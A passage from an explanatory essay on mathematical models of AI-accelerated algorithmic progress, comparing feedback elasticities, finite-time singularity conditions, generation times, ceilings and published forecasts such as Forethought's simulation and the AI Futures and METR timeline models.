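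He also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's assessment, published two months later, contradicts this, at least for Anthropic. An F of 0.1 to 0.2 would eventually make progress only 11 to 25 percent faster. That is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate unless the loop has strengthened, AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR guesses, or the acceleration is temporary. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

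Another reply concerns the future value of e_R. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields one can check the answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice. In mathematics, he says, AI went from poor to superhuman within a few years. He adds that an AI researcher working ten times as fast as a person, without nights or weekends off, would do about 50 times as much work per week. That would multiply labour but not the chips for experiments. His comparison with mathematics is more important, since it implies that e_R could rise abruptly. But AI research may not be that easy to check. One can measure a training speed-up in minutes, but it may take a full-scale training run to find out whether a new architecture was worth pursuing.

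### Better at optimising, but not at everything

So far C has stood for both the ability to do AI research and ability in general. The loop depends only on research ability. If getting better at optimising algorithms helps AI get better still at optimising them, efficiency can accelerate while the same models improve only slowly at running a business or caring for patients.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, the ability that helps with algorithms, from broad capability, the ability that matters for the wider economy. Only narrow capability enters F. The growth rate of broad capability equals the growth rate of efficiency times the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency, so broad capability accelerates only if that elasticity doesn't fall too fast.

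Suppose that for every 1 percent rise in A, the growth rate of efficiency rises by 0.1 percent and the elasticity of broad capability falls by 0.2 percent. The growth rate of broad capability then falls by 0.1 percent. The company's algorithms improve faster and faster, but its models' broader abilities improve more and more slowly. This could happen if broader work depends on data that better algorithms can't replace.

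Some evidence is consistent with this. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Slow adoption could also explain this result, so the survey doesn't show that the models lack the ability.

AI could also be good at improving only some algorithms. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts total compute to 55 percent, so A rises only 1.8-fold, and no improvement to that process could more than double A. Other algorithms have a natural ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In both cases F may exceed 1 for a while and then fall below it, which Cunningham and colleagues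 call a growth spurt.

They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and least with designing new architectures. But a system that is only good at optimisation might still discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. AI judgement also shows signs of improving. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time.

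### Gains that need larger training runs

Efficiency gains may also fail to translate into capability as the calibration assumes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of better algorithms depends on scale, whereas the calibration assumes that doubling A does as much as doubling T at any scale. Drawing on that work, Cunningham and colleagues report that pretraining efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale.

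An extreme example shows why this matters for a loop on fixed chips. Suppose that

C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. As long as A is below T, capability is A × T, as in the usual model. Once A is above T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability is stuck at T² until the company trains on more compute.

| Efficiency (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
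| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, the company has algorithms ten times as good as in the second, but not the compute to benefit from them. The elasticity e_C has dropped from 1 to 0, and F has fallen with it. The loop has stopped, no matter how high r is or how much capability helps research.

Past data wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Once A is above T, capability rises with the square of T, so a study of how capability responds to compute would find an elasticity of 2. Someone who assumed efficiency had the same effect would put e_C at 2 when it was 0. The estimate of 6.5 relies on this assumption. Reality is presumably less extreme, since small models have improved too, but a lower e_C for a company with fixed compute would raise the 15 percent threshold.

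Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason for optimism about progress with fixed compute. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale partly because companies kept building larger models and paid for research that suited them. If compute stopped growing, people and AI systems would have more reason to look for algorithms that make good use of small training runs, as some academic groups already do. It is unclear how far research could change direction, because nobody at the frontier has had to work for long without more compute.

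### Choosing a scale for capability

Because capability has no natural unit, the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and on that scale the programs have improved exponentially.

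Language models have the same problem. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five points on its index correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, starting from an hour and an index of 150 (invented starting points), progress looks like this:

| Months | Time horizon | Index | Exponential of the index, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
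| 0 | 1 hour | 150 | 1 |
| 3.6 | 2 hours | 155 | 148 |
| 7.2 | 4 hours | 160 | 22,000 |
| 10.8 | 8 hours | 165 | 3.3 million |

The index rises in a straight line, so its percentage growth rate falls. The time horizon grows exponentially. The exponential of the index, which Cunningham and colleagues use as C, also grows exponentially but far faster. These columns describe the same models, and the three-million-fold rise in C over 11 months does not mean that a model became three million times as useful.

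The individual elasticities depend on the scale used for capability. If C is the time horizon, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 index points, or 0.9 doublings of the horizon, so e_C is 0.9 instead of 6.5. Research effort doubles twice over 16 points, or 3.2 doublings of the horizon, so e_R is about 0.63 instead of 0.09. The product is 0.56 on both scales because capability is an intermediate step in the loop and its unit cancels out. The condition for efficiency to accelerate therefore doesn't depend on how anyone scores models.

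Whether capability accelerates depends on the scale used to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues find that e_C has been roughly constant over a wide range of training compute, so their C, the exponential of the index, accelerates whenever efficiency does. This needn't hold for other measures of capability.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed has the same weakness, because it depends on comparing a rise in points at a high level with a rise at a lower one. Stretching or squeezing the upper part of the scale could make Anthropic's line straight, but it would also bend the line of any other company that had passed through those levels at a steady pace. The time two companies take to get from one given level of performance to another can be compared on any scale, because it depends only on dates.

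Ord shows that a finite-time singularity also persists under many changes of scale. If a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm. Two measures either both have a singularity on the same date or both have none, as long as neither can grow without limit while the other stays finite.

Some pairs of measures fail this test. A system that gets 90 percent of its tasks right fails once in 10 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9 percent right fails once in 1,000. At 100 percent, the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite, although nothing extraordinary has happened. Ord points out that the time horizon is somewhat like this. A model with an infinite horizon could do benchmark-type tasks of any length with perfect reliability, but it could still be worse than people at learning from experience or at work where nobody can easily check the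 result.

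## Whether a constant-elasticity function is the right shape

In Jones's equation, λ and β are the same at every level of A. Once AI supplies the effort on a fixed stock of chips, a 1 percent rise in A therefore changes dA/dt by 1+λ−β percent, whether A is 10 or 10 billion. Nobody has observed A over such a range. The largest estimated gain in A for GPT-2 is about 700-fold, while forecasts of an intelligence explosion apply the equation to gains of a million-fold or far more.

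### From a power law to any function

Ord replaces the power law with the general form dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays above zero. Since time is distance divided by speed, a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the steps from the starting level A0 to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

If this integral is finite, A has a finite-time singularity at t*. Otherwise, A stays finite at every date, however fast it grows.

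When f is a power of A, the integral is finite exactly when the power is above 1. So every power law that makes A outgrow all exponentials also produces a singularity. This isn't true of functions in general. Take

dA/dt = A ln A

The percentage growth rate is ln A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. The time A takes to reach a given level is, up to a constant, the integral of 1/(A ln A), which is ln(ln A). This also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so A does not become infinite at any finite time. It grows as A0 to the power e^t, a double exponential. Starting from 2, with time in years, A is about 170 after two years and 1.1 million after three, and has 45 digits after five.

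Squaring the logarithm in A ln A brings the singularity back. The range of functions between exponential growth and a singularity is therefore narrow, and Ord accepts that a little duplication or extra difficulty could easily push growth out of it. Still, A ln A could arise naturally if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to ln A because they learn from one another.

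### How long each turn of the loop takes

A differential equation assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company first has to train, test and deploy the better model. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the "generation time". It can be decades for a new way of manufacturing chips, months for a better method of pretraining, or seconds for a change to the software that lets a model use tools.

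If progress comes in steps, A is finite after any finite number of them. A singularity requires infinitely many steps before a fixed date, so the time per step has to shrink fast enough for the total to be finite. A also has to grow without limit, but the gain per step can be small.

Suppose A starts at 2 and the first cycle takes six months. In one case, every cycle takes six months and squares A. In the other, each cycle takes half as long as the one before and adds 1 to A.

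| Cycles completed | Fixed cycle, A squared | Date | Halving cycle, A rises by 1 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 months | 3 | 6 months |
| 2 | 16 | 1 year | 4 | 9 months |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 2.5 years | 7 | 11.6 months |
| 10 | a number with 309 digits | 5 years | 12 | 9 hours before the end of year 1 |
| Infinitely many | – | never | infinite | 1 year |

Only the halving cycle produces a singularity, although its gains are tiny. It is also physically absurd, because the 60th cycle would last less than a billionth of a second, and A would still be only 62. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that take seconds cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower loops kept up. He therefore expects any explosive growth to be faster than exponential but without a singularity.

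Doubling times can't replace generation times in this test. With the fixed cycle, each cycle contains more doublings than the last, so the doubling time falls towards zero even though there is no singularity. Ord suggests that regulators could require frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

A delay has the same effect on the semi-endogenous loop. Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes a time τ to return as greater research productivity. With constant elasticities and AI doing all the research, the growth rate becomes

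g_A(t) = δ [K A(t−τ)]^λ A(t)^(−β)

Research effort at any time depends on the level of A τ earlier. That level was finite, so A stays finite over the next interval of length τ, and by the same argument over every later one. With r above 1 and any fixed delay, A still outgrows every exponential, but it no longer becomes infinite in finite time.

The delay also limits how fast an acceleration can build up. Burtsev finds that a small lead over the expected path, measured on a logarithmic scale, can grow at a rate of at most ln(r)/τ, so it multiplies by at most r per cycle. If r is 1.2 and the cycle takes half a year, the lead grows by at most 20 percent per cycle, or 44 percent a year. More chips or researchers bring the loop closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher r raises it.

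### Ceilings

With a power law, even a very high β only slows the growth of A. Ord points out that this results from the formula, and that a more flexible function can easily level off. It could level off far below any limit on intelligence. Progress might stop at the best that neural networks or silicon chips can do, or at what AI can learn from the available data. It might stop earlier because of weaknesses in the AI system that started the process.

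A minimum generation time lets A keep rising but stops its growth from speeding up forever. If each cycle improves A by the same percentage, Ord thinks growth could start as an exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI shortens the cycles. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, and A would finally level off.

Burtsev's improvement function puts a ceiling on capability. Capability is 0 today and 1 at the limit of the current research paradigm, and the ease of further progress is proportional to the square of the remaining distance. Halfway to the limit, the same effort achieves a quarter as much as it does today. Every acceleration therefore ends, because the reproduction number falls below its threshold of 1 near the limit.

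In the example scenarios, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, is at 0.5. Superintelligence, meaning much better performance on the same tasks, is at 0.8. The delay is half a year.

| Strength of the feedback | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
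| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

At a strength of 0.5, the loop never reaches the threshold, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. At a strength of 3, the loop is above the threshold only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.3. It falls back below the threshold well before AGI, but the time from AGI to superintelligence is still only a sixth of what it would have been.

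The dates shouldn't be read as forecasts, because Burtsev set the 24 years to match expert surveys. No data determine the feedback strengths, so he chose them to produce different patterns. A new architecture could also move the limit outwards and start another acceleration.

### Years of progress in one year

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate the semi-endogenous function with a ceiling and uncertain parameters. Their simulation starts when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds the stock of chips constant.

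Labour and experiments combine in a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour has the exponent α. The return to labour alone is therefore λα/β, which has to exceed 1 for progress to speed up. The median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, so the return is 1.2. Each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by

2^(p(1 − 1/return)), where p = λα

At the median values, each doubling initially makes progress 3.5 percent faster. But the return, which starts at 1.2, falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do.

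| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to labour | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The evidence for these ranges is mixed. For the initial speed-up, Forethought used a survey of five AI researchers, other researchers' guesses about working with less compute, and a simple economic model. Most results were between 10 and 28, and Forethought deliberately chose a cautious median of 8. For the return, it started from the 1.4 estimated for computer vision and reached 1.2 after making adjustments much like those in the earlier work on returns and a reduction for growing difficulty.

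Forethought estimates the distance to the limit by comparing AI training with human learning. It assumes that training the first such AI takes about 10^28 operations, while the brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a gain of about 10,000-fold, or between 100-fold and a million-fold after allowing for uncertainty. Learning could also become 4 to 10 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more efficient than a person's, for instance through better data. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year.

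The results are in years of overall AI progress. Since Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to compute, software alone has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. The last column is a separate calculation of how often the initial speed-up alone would be enough if the pace never changed and software had no limit.

| Progress | Within | Share of simulations | With the initial speed-up alone |
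|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the acceleration in some simulations roughly offsets the slowdown in others, so the feedback hardly changes the totals. The one-year results therefore depend heavily on the guess about the initial speed-up. The feedback matters much more for short bursts of progress.

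The falling return also matters a great deal. At the median values, the return drops to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit, which is less than two years' worth of progress, and progress slows from then on. If the return had stayed at 1.2, the same starting values would have produced a singularity after 11 months. With the falling return, software makes roughly four years' worth of progress in those 11 months.

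Forethought admits that its assumption about how returns fall "could easily be very wrong in either direction." Returns might fall early because many improvements need huge experiments, or hold up until software is close to its limit. The simulation also leaves out new paradigms, sudden dead ends and any growth in compute. It assumes that extra effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in the past.

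One variant allows for the time it takes to train each new model. The company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, so training speeds up along with the rest of the research. The results barely change, but this variant has no minimum training time, which is the limit Ord considers most likely. In another variant, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent, presumably because this variant assumes a higher return and a more distant limit.

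### Are the inputs just guesses?

Some readers objected that the simulation is much more elaborate than its evidence justifies. For example, it assumes that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could make learning 3 to 30 times as efficient, and they asked why the figure could not be 3 million. They worried that equations and thousands of runs would make people overestimate how much anyone knows about the limits of software.

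Davidson replied that the model is only four lines long, and that most of the work went into estimating its inputs. Writing the assumptions as equations lets other people see what follows from them and try their own values. He agreed that the estimate of the limit was especially speculative and that a much wider range would be fair, but he thought the estimate contained some information. Ten years of progress would take about ten orders of magnitude, while Epoch AI had found no well-supported gain much above two orders of magnitude at a fixed level of performance.

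He also tested raising the maximum gain beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. This barely changed the chance of three years of progress in one year, but it raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from around 15 percent to around 25 percent.

So the critics are right about the most extreme outcomes, which depend on a number that nobody can estimate well. The three-year result depends less on the limit, but it relies on the initial speed-up. The main evidence for that speed-up is also a few researchers' guesses, and removing the equations wouldn't improve the guesses about either number.

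### Other functions in use

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes research effort differently. It keeps Jones's equation for software but defines effort as the rate at which a company can run experiments multiplied by research taste. The rate depends on coding labour and compute, and research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

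Coding labour and compute are complements in this model, so adding coding labour without more compute helps less and less. Better taste can continue to help because it makes each experiment more valuable. Once AI does all the research, taste alone can sustain an acceleration if each doubling of effective compute raises taste by more than β doublings. In the median case taste doesn't rise that much, and each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings get shorter. Compute also grows in the model, so progress can be fast without this acceleration.

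The shape of the function can affect forecasts. The group's previous model was implicitly fully endogenous, meaning that progress didn't get harder. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that correcting this and lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems help made the forecast for a superhuman coder about two years later.

The path of the time horizon matters even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the newer model for being sensitive to whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. Changing that assumption alone could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33.

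New evidence has moved the forecast much less. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly. Kokotajlo had written in December 2025 that disputes about how to model the period after automation mattered more than evidence about parameter values.

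Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies another function directly to capability:

dF/dt = θ e^(ρF) (xK)^(1/2)

F is an index that runs from 0, when AI can do all software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Here K is the company's total compute, and x is the share used for capability research. Quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the speed of research. With ρ = ln 10, research is also ten times as fast at F = 1 as at F = 0 for the same compute. Compute grows eightfold between those points, which speeds up research by another factor of 2.8, for a total of 28.

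Gan sets θ so that the whole process takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project. Capability passes the halfway point only in month 15. The paper is about safety regulation and uses these values as an illustration, not as estimates.

This function looks quite different from a power law but contains one. If A is defined as e^(ρF), then dA/dt is proportional to A squared, as in the third toy function, and growing compute makes A grow even faster. If the equation held past F = 1, capability would become infinite about five weeks after the 18 months end. Gan stops at 1, so this doesn't affect the results, but using the same equation to predict what happens next would make no sense.

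### How far a power law can be trusted

Almost any smooth curve looks straight on logarithmic axes over a short enough stretch, so a power law is reasonable for predicting the next few doublings, or the effect of somewhat more effort next year. But very different functions can have the same slope over that stretch.

The elasticity of A ln A, for example, is 1 + 1/ln A. When A is about 22,000, this is 1.1, the same as for the power law A^1.1. Suppose A starts at this value under both functions and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year. The table shows the factor by which A has grown since the start, with an ordinary exponential for comparison.

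| Years | Exponential | A ln A | A^1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 148 | 660 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 8,100 | 2.2 million | 10 billion |
| 10 | 22,000 | 29 million | no finite value |

After one year, A ln A and A^1.1 differ by only 0.2 percent, and the exponential is 5 percent lower. No measurement of algorithmic efficiency is nearly that precise. After ten years, A^1.1 has reached a singularity, which the other two never do. A function about to level off could also look the same in the first year.

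More precise data over the same range would improve forecasts of the next few years but would not settle whether t* is finite, because that depends on f at levels nobody has reached. Ord concludes that an elasticity above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither is conclusive. He also recommends tracking how the elasticity is changing, and how far and how quickly companies can shorten the generation time.

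Some important predictions don't depend on the end of the process. If AI made research ten times as fast and the shape of the curve stayed the same, a company would make a decade of progress every year. Ord thinks even that could be dangerously fast.
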